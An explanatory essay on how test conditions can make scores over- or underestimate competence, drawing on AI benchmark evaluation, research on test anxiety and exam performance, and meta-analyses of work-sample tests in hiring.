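# How test conditions misjudge competence in people and AI systems

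## How the conditions of a test can separate a score from competence

A test samples what a person or an artificial intelligence (AI) system does under conditions the tester has chosen, but the tester nearly always wants to know how they will perform outside the test. An airline, for example, can use an hour in a simulator to judge cheaply and safely how a pilot will fly. In the simulator, however, the pilot knows that an examiner is watching, emergencies arrive one after another, and a mistake kills nobody. Any of these differences can make the score understate or overstate how well the pilot would fly a real plane.

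Psychologists worked out a vocabulary for this problem in people, and researchers who test AI systems have borrowed much of it.

### Competence, performance and score

*Competence*, which AI researchers usually call *capability*, is what a person or system can do under suitable conditions. *Performance* is what that person or system does on a given occasion, under the conditions at the time. A *score* is the number that a marking rule assigns to a performance.

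The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction to comparisons of people with machines. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of *swim*. A listener who gets lost among clauses nested inside clauses has run out of working memory but still knows the grammar. Someone who speaks only English and cannot follow Mandarin does lack the knowledge, but the failure alone would not distinguish this case from the other two.

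Success is as ambiguous as failure. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) compare a student who passes by cheating with one who knows the material but fails out of nerves. They complain that AI researchers discount a model's successes but almost always take its failures at face value.

Nobody can observe competence directly, so testers have to infer it, often by changing the conditions and seeing how performance changes. When psychologists showed babies puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, the babies stared longer at the floating ones. Firestone takes this to mean that babies know things fall, even though they drop their toys, and that poor motor control hides this knowledge. In other cases, changing the conditions reveals no hidden competence. Chimpanzees may fail to speak English because they have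 the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that the competence was missing.

Test conditions can explain some machine failures but not others. An image classifier that labels a pattern of grey bars "crossword puzzle" must choose from a fixed list of labels, which makes its answer less absurd than it looks. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar list, they chose the machine's label more often than chance would predict. However, nine image networks that Kim and colleagues trained stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone found no difference in conditions that could explain the result.

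The danger in this reasoning is that a determined defender could blame every failure on the test conditions. Some conditions also produce success artificially. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine telling a language model to answer 57 to every question, and then asking it for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer would be correct, but only because of the instruction. So "suitable conditions" cannot mean any conditions under which the model gives the right answer. On their account, roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and success by coincidence does not count.

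*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a capability as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks. The standard mathematics for this comes from educational testing. In the simplest model, a test-taker of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)). The probability is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. Statisticians estimate both quantities from a table of which test-takers answered which questions correctly, and a reliable estimate takes many questions. The formula has no term for the room, the time limit or the instructions, so if these hold one test-taker back on every question, the estimate of θ comes out lower.

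### What goes into a test of a language model

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its core is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and scores how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Engineers have to add the software that cuts text into tokens and the procedure that picks the next token from the scores.

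The tester must also write a *prompt*, the text the model receives, including instructions, examples and the question. To test addition, the tester could present the pair (23, 34) as "What is 23 + 34?" or in many other ways. A model's score can change with the wording or layout even when the meaning stays the same, which researchers call prompt-format sensitivity.

Researchers compare models using a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The scorer checks whether each answer exactly matches the right one, and the result is taken as a measure of "multi-step mathematical reasoning". The *test setup*, or harness, around the model consists of the prompts, any tools such as web search, the memory, the limits on time and tokens, and the grading.

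Tests of people also have a setup, though a more familiar one. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man named Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Before anyone can test him, someone must decide how bright the room will be, how long he may look and whether he may pick the vase up. None of these choices is neutral, and every performance happens under some conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) applies this to AI, arguing that a claim about what a model can do is really about one testing configuration unless it explains how the testers got the model to do it.

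### The error of a test

If every performance has its conditions, a test can be wrong only in relation to some other conditions that matter more. That suggests a definition:

error of a test = expected score under test conditions − expected score under the conditions of intended use

"Expected" means the average over many repetitions, so one lucky or unlucky result does not count as error. A translator who averages 62 in the examination hall but would average 75 on comparable texts at a desk with a dictionary has a test error of −13, which means the test underestimates her. A positive error means the test overestimates. The formula compares two performances and leaves out competence because nobody can measure it.

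The same test can err in opposite directions for different users. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models organisations that choose an AI system by its benchmark score, although each has its own mix of tasks. The system does worse in *deployment*, its use for real work, exactly when it is weakest at the tasks an organisation uses most. Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of routine tasks and 30% of difficult ones. It scores 60% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. In a firm whose work is four-fifths routine, it will succeed on 78% of tasks, so the benchmark underestimates it by 18 points. If the firm's work is four-fifths difficult, the success rate will be 42% and the benchmark overestimates the system by the same amount.

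Those success rates come from a worked example in *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026). A second system in the example also succeeds at 90% of routine tasks, but at 70% of difficult ones, so it beats the first on any common set of tasks that includes difficult ones. However, users respond to what they see. People with the stronger system bring it difficult tasks eight times in nine, while people with the weaker system do so one time in nine. The stronger system then succeeds 72% of the time and the weaker one 83%, so a manager who counted successes in daily work would choose the weaker system. A stated use therefore has to include the tasks as well as the surroundings, and a record from real work does not automatically correct a test's errors.

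### Two threats to what a score means

A test's *construct* is the ability or quality it is meant to measure. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, named two ways a test can mismeasure its construct and held that both occur in every assessment.

*Construct-irrelevant variance* is variation in scores caused by something other than what the test is meant to measure. It can make a test too hard for some people, as when a history paper demands so much reading that weak readers lose marks for history they know. Test anxiety, the worry and bodily arousal that evaluation brings on, can do the same. Construct-irrelevant variance can also make a test too easy, as when a candidate already knows a reading-comprehension passage so well that their score is little evidence of comprehension.

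Language models also face irrelevant difficulty. To test whether a model tracks English grammar, researchers can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better, or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Millière and Rathkopf report that Hu and Frank often got better results with the second method. The first method also requires the model to judge sentences, which is a separate skill. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21.1% required a specific output format, which may itself be hard for models to produce.

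*Construct underrepresentation* is a test's failure to cover important parts of the construct. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park would leave out driving in traffic, which is most of driving. Bean and colleagues point out that some AI benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A high score on these questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in their review used complete real-world tasks. Leaving out part of the construct can also make a score too low, as it would for someone who is clumsy in a car park but excellent in traffic.

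Whether a test demand is irrelevant depends on what the tester wants to conclude. Messick points out that if a job requires reading, reading demands in the test are not a flaw when predicting success in that job, though they still distort the score as a measure of subject knowledge. He therefore located validity in the meaning and use of scores, not in the test.

### When the error changes the ranking

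Only some errors in test scores lead to choosing the wrong candidate. Suppose two systems, A and B, have expected scores of 80 and 70 in the intended use, and both take two different tests.

| | System A | System B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | 80 | 70 | +10 |
| Test with a uniform shift | 65 | 55 | +10 |
| Test with an interaction | 60 | 68 | −8 |

In the first test, the conditions lowered each system's score by 15 points. This is a *uniform shift*, which makes the scores wrong but leaves the ranking correct. A buyer can still use the scores to choose the better system, but a buyer who requires a score of at least 70 will reject both, even though both would have met that standard in use.

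In the second test, the conditions lowered A's score by 20 points and B's by only 2. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, because the effect of the conditions depends on who is taking the test. A's lead in the test equals A's lead in use plus the difference between the two errors: 10 + (−20 − (−2)) = −8. So an interaction reverses a ranking only if the errors differ by more than the real gap, which is more likely when the gap is small.

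A test setup can also affect some AI models' scores more than others. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three setups on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder of the two levels tested, the gap between the best and worst setup was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5. The larger figure is less certain because it excludes runs spoiled by a software fault (the gap is 14 points if those count as failures) and because the simplest setup had somewhat different tools from the other two. Still, the effect of the setup differed significantly between models however Starace analyzed the data.

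Giving every model the same prompt does not remove the problem, since one prompt may suit one model and hamper another.

### Correlation, and what it cannot detect

Comparing rankings by eye is impractical with more than a handful of test-takers, so researchers use a *correlation*, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. They compute it by expressing each score as a distance above or below its average, in standard deviations (the typical spread of the scores), then multiplying each test-taker's two distances and averaging the products. The correlation is 1 if every test-taker's two distances are the same, and about 0 if one measure carries no information about the other.

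A *validity coefficient* is the correlation between a test score and a later measure of the performance the test is meant to predict, such as a supervisor's rating after a year. If the coefficient is 0.5 and an applicant scores one standard deviation above average on the test, the best straight-line prediction is that their job performance will be half a standard deviation above average.

Adding 15 points to everyone's test score does not change how the scores correlate with another measure, because each person's distance from the average stays the same. A high validity coefficient, which is a correlation of this kind, is therefore good evidence that a test puts people in roughly the right order, but no evidence that the scores are at the right level. The right order is enough for an employer filling ten posts from a hundred applicants, but a licensing board with a pass mark also needs the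 level to be right.

Correlations between tests can also show that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the competence being tested. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and asked which benchmarks rank the models alike. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). They also examined BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, in which one question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy tracked rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues acknowledge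 that they did not separate out general ability, which may raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

### Which error costs more

An overestimate and an underestimate of equal size rarely do equal harm. In hiring, an overestimate puts someone into a job they cannot do, while an underestimate loses a good candidate whom the employer may never hear of again. The overestimate usually does more harm, both in hiring and when a hospital or bank puts an AI system to work. But *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government evaluators called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that one hiring tool may aim to miss no strong candidates and another to filter out weak ones, depending on what the business needs.

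When a tester wants to rule out a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the more serious mistake is to conclude wrongly that the model lacks it. A failed test is reassuring, but the model may have failed because of a poor prompt or a missing tool. Suppose that needless precautions do 1 unit of harm, and that going without precautions does 99 units if the model has the ability. Precautions are then worth taking as soon as the probability of the ability exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If a capable model might fail the test one time in ten for irrelevant reasons, a failure will often not bring the probability that low.

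When testers want to find the most that a model can do, they adjust prompts and settings until its performance stops improving, which they call *elicitation*. Even then, they usually treat the result as a lower bound, as Starace notes of METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. A buyer who wants to know how the same model will behave in everyday use needs a different test, with the prompts and tools that the staff will use.

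## What test anxiety does to people's scores

Test anxiety is the best-known condition that might make a test underestimate people. *A review of the literature concerning anxiety for educational assessment* (Howard, 2020), written for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, cites estimates that about five pupils in a class of 30 have high levels of it. If nerves lower those pupils' marks, their results understate what they know. Anxious students get lower marks on average, but researchers disagree about whether the exam itself causes the gap.

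### Worry, arousal and working memory

Psychologists usually treat test anxiety as a trait, a lasting tendency to find evaluation threatening. They distinguish it from state anxiety, which is how anxious someone feels at a given moment. In 1967 Liebert and Morris divided test anxiety into two parts. *Worry* is concern about how one is performing, including thoughts of failure and its consequences. *Emotionality* is the physical and emotional reaction, such as a racing heart, sweating or nausea.

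The leading account of how anxiety could lower a score is attentional control theory, which *Does Increased Effort Compensate for Performance Debilitating Test Anxiety?* applies to school exams. According to the theory, when students see an exam as a threat to something they care about, such as a university place or their view of themselves as clever, their attention shifts from the questions to the threat. Worry then takes up part of their working memory, the small store that holds information while they use it. They find it harder to keep out irrelevant thoughts and to switch between the parts of a problem. Someone multiplying 47 by 6 in their head, for example, has to remember 240 while working out 42, and a thought about failing can make them forget the 240.

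In this theory, anxiety also motivates people to try harder, which can keep their answers accurate but slow them down. So anxiety should lower scores most when a task demands a lot of working memory or time is short.

*Does Increased Effort Compensate* studied 466 pupils in four English schools, who filled in questionnaires three or four months before their final exams. Pupils who worried more or had stronger bodily symptoms of anxiety got lower grades. Bodily symptoms were less strongly linked to grades among pupils who said they worked hard, but the link between worry and grades was no weaker for these pupils. One explanation is that worry and a difficult exam together overload working memory, and effort cannot compensate for this. However, the questions were about working hard in general, so the result is limited evidence about effort in the exam hall. The analysis also did not control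 for what the pupils already knew.

Schillinger, Mosbacher and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Worries in Explaining the Link Between Test Anxiety*, cast doubt on the idea that worry is the main way test anxiety lowers scores. They gave 730 university students timed tests of intelligence and mathematics, then a questionnaire that separated worry from distraction by unrelated thoughts, lack of confidence and bodily arousal. Distraction and lack of confidence each helped to predict scores when the other components were held constant, but worry and arousal did not. The finding about distraction is consistent with an attentional theory. The finding about confidence is harder to interpret, because students who are bad at mathematics have good reason to lack confidence, and these students answered the questionnaire just after taking the tests.

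### How large the association is

Hembree's 1988 synthesis of 562 studies found a correlation of −0.24 between test anxiety and scores on aptitude and achievement tests. *Test anxiety effects, predictors, and correlates* (von der Embse and colleagues, 2018) combined 238 newer studies. Putwain, Jansen in de Wal and van Alphen (2023), in *Academic Buoyancy*, report its correlations with achievement tests as −0.29 for the cognitive part of test anxiety and −0.18 for the emotional part. *Test anxiety in primary school children*, which covers 76 studies and 53,617 children aged 5 to 12, found correlations of about −0.2 between test anxiety and both mathematics and literacy.

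With a correlation of −0.24, a student who is one standard deviation more anxious than average is expected to score about a quarter of a standard deviation below average. Anxiety accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores (0.24 squared), so many anxious students still outscore calm ones. But a quarter of a standard deviation could be enough for a student near a pass mark to lose their place.

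### Interference or deficit

This correlation has two rival explanations. The *interference* explanation is that anxious people know more than they show, because anxiety disrupts recall and reasoning during the test. The *deficit* explanation is that they have learned less, perhaps because they study badly, and are anxious because they know it. Interference would give anxious students a negative test error, as defined earlier, but if the deficit explanation is right, their low scores are accurate.

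Anxiety could also lower scores by making it difficult to study before the exam. The student would then learn less, but the exam would still correctly measure what they had learned. Studies showing that anxiety lowers achievement therefore do not show that exams underestimate anxious people, although writers on the subject often treat the two claims as the same.

Hembree thought the evidence favoured interference. In *The Nature, Effects, and Relief of Mathematics Anxiety* (1990), he wrote that his earlier synthesis had found that test anxiety causes poor performance. More recent work has tended to support the deficit explanation, mainly because researchers began to measure what students knew before the exam.

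The usual tool for this is a *partial correlation*, which estimates how closely two things would be related among people who are equal on a third. For anxiety (A), exam score (E) and knowledge (K), it is:

partial correlation = (r_AE − r_AK × r_KE) / √((1 − r_AK²) × (1 − r_KE²))

Each r is the ordinary correlation between the two things in its subscript. Suppose anxiety correlates −0.25 with exam scores and −0.30 with knowledge, and knowledge correlates 0.80 with exam scores. Differences in knowledge alone would then produce a correlation of −0.30 × 0.80 = −0.24 between anxiety and exam scores, which is nearly all of the −0.25. Dividing the remaining −0.01 by the formula's denominator, 0.57, gives a partial correlation of about −0.02. Anxious students in this example get lower marks, but they do about as well as calm students who know as much, so the exam has almost no bias against them.

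If anxiety had correlated −0.40 with exam scores and the other two correlations had stayed the same, the partial correlation would have been −0.28, and interference would be a good explanation. Either result depends on how well knowledge is measured. If the measure comes from another test that also makes people anxious, controlling for it will remove some of the interference the researcher is looking for.

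### From practice questions to the final exam

*Test Anxiety Does Not Predict Exam Performance When Knowledge Is Controlled For* (Theobald, Breitwieser and Brod, 2022) is the most detailed study of this kind. It followed 309 German medical students preparing for the second state exam, the last and most important exam of their degree. The exam has 230 multiple-choice questions spread over three days, and many require working out a diagnosis from a case history, blood values and images. That takes working memory, so any interference from anxiety ought to show in the scores.

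The students prepared on a digital platform that logged their answers to old exam questions. Theobald and colleagues used these logs to measure knowledge separately in ordinary practice (100 to 28 days before the exam) and in mock exams (the last 28 days). The mock exams used past papers of similar length and difficulty. The students rated their test anxiety at the start of the study and reported their exam results at the end.

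| | Average correct | Correlation with test anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Practice questions | 77% | −0.27 |
| Mock exams | 81% | −0.18 |
| Final exam | 81% | −0.20 |

Anxiety was at least as closely related to students' scores in ordinary practice, months before the final exam, as to their scores in the exam itself. If exam pressure were holding anxious students back, the relationship should have been strongest in the final exam.

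Theobald and colleagues then predicted exam results from anxiety and knowledge together. On its own, anxiety had a standardised coefficient of −0.20, so a student one standard deviation more anxious scored 0.20 standard deviations lower. The coefficient shrank to −0.07 when they controlled for mock exam results, and to −0.01 when they controlled for practice results instead. Neither adjusted coefficient differed significantly from zero. They also checked whether anxiety did more harm to students with a small working memory, as the theory would suggest, and found no sign that it did.

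The paper's subtitle claims "strong evidence" against interference, which is fair for large effects but too strong for small ones. The 95% confidence interval around the −0.07 runs from −0.15 to 0.01. Exam scores had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so an effect of −0.07 is about half a percentage point, or one question on a 230-question exam, and an effect of −0.15 is two or three questions. Interference of that size could easily exist, though few students would pass or fail because of it.

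Mock exams can cause anxiety too, and many of the students were probably tense by the time they sat them, since their daily ratings of tension rose as the real exam approached. Theobald and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the earlier practice questions, and the coefficient was even closer to zero. However, if anxiety also disrupts thinking during everyday practice, no comparison between practice and exam will reveal that effect.

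Medical students are also an unusual group. They are high achievers, and these students had spent months practising the kind of question they would meet in the exam. Earlier experiments by Beilock and colleagues found that practising under test conditions can protect people from the effects of pressure, so interference may be worse when a test is unfamiliar. Theobald and colleagues reply that the raw correlation of −0.20 is about what other studies find in less selected groups. This is only a partial answer, because correlations of the same size could have different causes in different groups.

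The anxiety questionnaire also had a weakness. One of its five items was "I worry whether I have studied enough", which will pick out students who are reasonably worried because they are poorly prepared, whether or not nerves affect them in the exam.

The logs also suggest where the gap in knowledge came from. Anxious students improved more slowly over the 72 days of practice. Feeling tense in the morning did not predict worse practice that day, but a bad day of practice predicted more tension the next morning. The effect was tiny (a coefficient of −0.04) but in the direction that the deficit explanation predicts. *Addressing Test Anxiety in High-Achieving Schools* mentions a similar pattern in other research, where students' anxiety after a test predicts their score better than their anxiety before it.

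### GCSE grades in England

Jerrim (2022), in *Test anxiety*, asked the same question about teenagers across England. Pupils there take GCSE exams at 15 or 16, and colleges and employers use the grades for years afterwards. About six months before their GCSEs in 2016, 5,194 pupils took part in PISA, an international survey that tests reading, mathematics and science. PISA results have no consequences for the pupils, who never learn them, so the test should cause much less anxiety than a GCSE. If high stakes hold anxious pupils back, those pupils should do worse at GCSE than their PISA scores would suggest.

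Jerrim sorted the pupils into ten equal groups by how strongly they agreed with five statements about worry and nerves. Before adjustment, the most anxious tenth were 0.93 of a grade behind the least anxious tenth in GCSE mathematics. Among pupils at the same school with similar backgrounds and PISA scores, the difference was 0.27 of a grade. It fell to 0.14 when Jerrim also controlled for pupils' test scores from the end of primary school. (The press release, *Study: High anxiety about GCSE exams has no effect on grades* (2022), gives the difference as one-fifth of a grade.) For total points across eight subjects, the adjusted difference was close to zero.

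The results also count against the popular idea that a moderate amount of anxiety is best, because pupils in the middle of the anxiety scale did not do better than both the least and the most anxious pupils. Schillinger and colleagues looked for a similar peak at moderate levels of bodily arousal and found none.

Anxiety could interfere with pupils' exam performance even if the difference in grades is small. Howard notes in a review that grades are coarse, and a pupil in the middle of a grade band can lose three marks without changing grade. Some anxious pupils get extra time or a separate room, and Jerrim had no record of who did. Anxiety may also push pupils to revise more. If a nervous pupil gains five marks from extra revision and loses five by freezing in the exam, anxiety has no net effect on their grade, but the exam underestimates what they know by five marks.

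Putwain and colleagues, however, argue that test anxiety is more than a by-product of expecting to fail. They cite studies that followed students over time and found that test anxiety predicted later achievement even after controlling for earlier achievement and cognitive ability. They may well be right, but anxious students may also score lower later because they learned less between the two measurements.

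### What happens when anxiety falls

If anxiety interferes with performance, reducing it should raise scores. *A meta-analysis of test anxiety therapy outcome studies* (1986) combined 195 studies and found that treatment reduced self-reported anxiety by an average of 0.90 standard deviations but raised performance by only 0.21.

That is about what the interference explanation predicts, though it looks like a disappointing result. If Hembree's correlation of −0.24 came entirely from anxiety lowering scores, cutting anxiety by 0.90 standard deviations should raise scores by 0.90 × 0.24, or about 0.22 standard deviations. But some treatments for test anxiety also teach people how to study, which would raise scores under either explanation.

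Brief exercises just before an exam would be a cleaner test, because they leave no time to learn anything. Myers, Davis and Chan (2021), in *Does expressive writing or an instructional intervention reduce the impacts of test anxiety in a college classroom?*, tried two such exercises on students, one of them writing about their feelings. Neither improved exam scores. *Can we Mitigate the Impacts of Test Anxiety Through Reappraisal Interventions?* (2026) reports the same result in American science courses for an exercise that encourages students to view their nerves more positively. Theobald and colleagues treat earlier failures of this kind as support for their own view. But the exercises in these two studies also failed to reduce anxiety, so the results don't show how students would have scored if they had calmed down.

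### Experiments that add pressure

Anxious and calm people differ in many ways besides anxiety, so a gap between their scores may have other causes. Experimenters can avoid this problem by creating pressure themselves and deciding at random who faces it.

Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr studied *choking*, which means performing below one's skill level under pressure. In a 2005 experiment, they gave students arithmetic problems with and without pressure. To create the pressure, they offered money for good results, told each student that a partner was depending on them, and filmed them. On the harder problems, pressure lowered the scores of students with a large working memory but barely changed the scores of those with a small one. Beilock and Carr proposed that the stronger students relied on methods that needed a lot of working memory, and that worry used some of it up. Pressure therefore shrank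 the gap between stronger and weaker students, which is an interaction of the kind described earlier. Research on anxiety as a trait has sometimes found instead that people with a small working memory are harmed most, and nobody has fully reconciled the two findings.

An experiment on job interviews found a much larger effect. Software companies often ask applicants to solve a programming problem on a whiteboard while an interviewer watches and listens to them think aloud. In *Does Stress Impact Technical Interview Performance?*, Behroozi and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 48 computer science students to solve a problem either this way or alone at a whiteboard. The watched students performed less than half as well and showed more stress, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain with so few participants. Because talking while thinking is itself a burden, the experiment cannot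 separate the effect of being watched from the effect of having to explain. This hardly matters to an employer, because programmers do most of their work without being watched or having to think aloud. Being watched can also improve performance by making people try harder, which is why psychologists distinguish typical from maximum performance.

Akan, Yildirim and Wolf (2025), in *The Reassuring Absence of Acute Stress Effects on IQ Test Performance*, found no effect. Forty men took an intelligence test twice, four weeks apart. Before one of the tests, they held a hand in ice water while a stranger watched and a camera filmed them; before the other, they used warm water and nobody watched. The ice water raised their heart rate and their levels of the stress hormone cortisol, but their scores were no lower. However, the study had too few participants to reliably detect a small effect, such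 as a loss of three IQ points. The stress also came from the ice water and the camera rather than the test, and both were gone when the men began answering questions 25 minutes later. Nothing depended on their answers. Behroozi's students, by contrast, were under pressure while they were trying to think, which is the situation that attentional theories describe.

*Stereotype threat* is a more specific kind of pressure, the fear of confirming a negative stereotype about one's group. In 1995 Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson proposed that this fear makes people do worse on tests. In their experiments, Black students at Stanford University scored lower on difficult verbal questions when the experimenters described the test as a measure of ability. Hundreds of studies followed, including many on women and mathematics, but most were small, and journals tended to publish the ones that found an effect.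 Larger studies with methods fixed in advance have found less support for it. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018) tested more than 2,000 Dutch secondary school students and found that reminding girls of the stereotype had no overall effect on their mathematics scores. So stereotype threat is weak grounds for adjusting anyone's score, at least in ordinary school tests. One of the two exercises that Myers and colleagues tried came from this research, and it did not help anxious students either.

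### Whether anxiety biases the questions

Researchers can also look for interference within a single test. Anxiety biases a question if an anxious person and a calm person of equal ability have different chances of getting it right. Reeve and Bonaccio (2008) looked for this bias in university students' cognitive ability scores. As Jerrim reports, their results fitted the deficit explanation, and they concluded that high anxiety "simply accompanied lower ability". Sommer and Arendasy (2015) reached a similar conclusion from medical school entrance exams, where the stakes were real.

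This method misses anxiety that holds people back equally on every question. If anxiety hurts people only on questions that need a lot of working memory, those questions will look unusually hard for anxious people, and a statistician can spot the pattern. But an equal effect on every question only lowers the estimate of their ability, as the previous section explained. No analysis of the answers alone can then distinguish an anxious person from a calm but less able one, so the tester would also need to see how the anxious person performs without the pressure.

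## How well work-sample tests predict performance on the job

In a *work-sample test*, candidates do some of the job's tasks under standard conditions, and examiners score them with a scheme that experts in the occupation helped to write. An applicant for a mechanic's job might repair a gearbox, and an applicant for an office job might work through a tray of letters. Such a test should cover more of the job than an intelligence test does and demand less that is irrelevant to it. For about twenty years psychologists ranked work samples at or near the top of all hiring methods, but the estimate of how well they predict job performance has since fallen by more than a third as researchers obtained better data.

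### Signs and samples

The case for work samples goes back to a 1968 article by Wernimont and Campbell. Smith (1991) sets out their argument in *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*. They complained that psychologists used tests as *signs* of a person's dispositions. For example, an employer who gives a vocabulary test takes the score as a sign of intelligence and then assumes that intelligence will help in the job, and either inference can be wrong. A *sample* is a piece of the behaviour that the employer wants to predict, so it requires fewer inferences. Wernimont and Campbell held that past performance is the best predictor of future performance, so employers should search an applicant's working life for examples of what the job requires, and set a work sample if they find none.

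Asher and Sciarrino argued in 1974 that a test should predict better the more elements it shares with the job. One reason is that abilities can depend on each other. A mechanic who reads wiring diagrams well but cannot use a soldering iron gets little benefit from that reading skill. An employer who adds up separate test scores for reading and dexterity will miss this. A work sample also shows how people go about a task, such as whether they check a repair before moving on.

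Other explanations are less favorable to the tests. A work sample may pick out people who have done the job before, who may not have the most aptitude. That suits an employer who needs someone to start immediately, but not one who plans to train recruits from scratch. Gordon and Kleinman suggested that candidates may also try harder on a test that plainly resembles a job they want.

Individual studies have given very different results. Campion (1972) had maintenance mechanics at a food-processing company install pulleys and belts, repair a gearbox, align a motor and fit a bushing into a sprocket. Their scores correlated with their supervisors' ratings of their work, but none of their written test scores had a statistically significant correlation with those ratings. Inskeep (1971) gave sewing-machine operators three timed tasks that closely copied shirt-making and compared their results with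 their piece-rate earnings. The correlations were −0.02, −0.06 and −0.08, so the tests were useless for predicting earnings.

Chance explains some of this variation. Validation studies usually had only 40 to 70 employees, and with 50 employees, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.13 in either direction. Researchers therefore rely on meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies.

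### From 0.54 to 0.33

Hunter and Hunter (1984) estimated the average correlation between work-sample scores and job performance, called the validity coefficient, at 0.54. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) repeated the figure in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, which compared 19 selection methods. Work samples ranked first, slightly ahead of tests of general mental ability at 0.51.

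Hunter and Hunter did not list the studies behind their average, so nobody could check it directly. Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005), in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, reexamined the older literature to see what earlier reviewers had counted as work samples. Some were written tests of job knowledge, and others asked people what they would do in a situation without having them do it.

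In other studies, researchers kept only the best and worst thirds of the employees. Dropping the middle third exaggerates a correlation because it removes the people who differ least. If the correlation among all employees is 0.33, dropping the middle third raises it to about 0.39.

The worst fault was *contamination*. In some studies, the person who judged an employee's job performance had also run the work-sample test or knew the result. A supervisor who has just watched someone do well on the test may rate their daily work more generously, so the test appears to predict a rating it helped to produce. Six contaminated coefficients averaged 0.69.

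Roth and colleagues excluded such studies and added newer ones. The average correlation fell to 0.26, or 0.33 after a correction for error in the measures of job performance. The 0.33 is comparable to the older figure of 0.54, which includes the same correction. Even among the studies they included, those published up to 1982 had a higher corrected average (0.40) than later ones (0.31).

In 2022 Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens revised the whole ranking. SIOP, the American professional society for work psychologists, reports their estimates as 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, 0.40 for job-knowledge tests, 0.33 for work samples and 0.31 for tests of mental ability. The estimate for work samples fell from 0.54 because researchers threw out bad data and collected better data. The 2022 article is best known for criticizing a statistical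 correction for *range restriction*, but that criticism did not cause the drop. A note to Schmidt and Hunter's table states that the data on work samples did not allow that correction, so the 0.54 never included it.

### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Most validation studies measure job performance by asking a supervisor for a rating, and supervisors disagree. If two supervisors rate the same employees independently, the correlation between their ratings estimates the *reliability* of one supervisor's rating, the share of its variation that is not error. Error in the ratings makes a test look worse than it is, and the standard correction is:

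corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the performance measure)

The square root comes from a simple model in which a rating is the employee's true performance plus random error. If the ratings' reliability is 0.62, they correlate √0.62, or 0.79, with true performance. A test cannot predict random error, so its correlation with the ratings is only 0.79 times its correlation with true performance. Dividing the test's correlation with the ratings, 0.26, by 0.79 gives the corrected figure of 0.33.

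The corrected correlation depends on how reliable the researcher assumes the performance ratings are. An observed correlation of 0.26 becomes 0.36 if the reliability is 0.52, a common rule of thumb, and 0.38 if it is 0.46, an average for ratings of managers. A lower reliability estimate produces a larger correction and makes the test look more predictive, even though choosing a low estimate may seem cautious.

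Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, calls any use of corrected coefficients in hiring dubious. That seems too strong for this correction, since an employer gains from an employee's real work even if a supervisor misjudges it. But the formula corrects only for random error. If supervisors mostly see people on their best behaviour, their ratings are all biased in the same direction, and dividing by a square root doesn't remove that bias.

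### The dispute over range restriction

Suppose a bus company hires only applicants with high scores on a driving test. A year later, its drivers' test scores hardly predict who drives best because they are so similar, although the test may have been excellent at screening out bad drivers. The company wants to know how well the test works among all applicants, but it has performance ratings only for the people it hired, a problem called range restriction.

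If the company hired on the test alone, the usual correction is:

corrected r = u × r / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here u is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. If the company hires the top half of applicants, u is about 1.66, and a correlation of 0.33 among its drivers implies a correlation of about 0.50 among applicants.

The dispute is about when to apply such corrections. In a *predictive* study, applicants take the test, the employer hires some of them, and researchers later measure the performance of those hired. In a *concurrent* study, current employees take the test. About 80% of the studies in the meta-analyses that Sackett and colleagues examined were concurrent, but researchers had based the size of the correction on predictive studies and applied it to both kinds.

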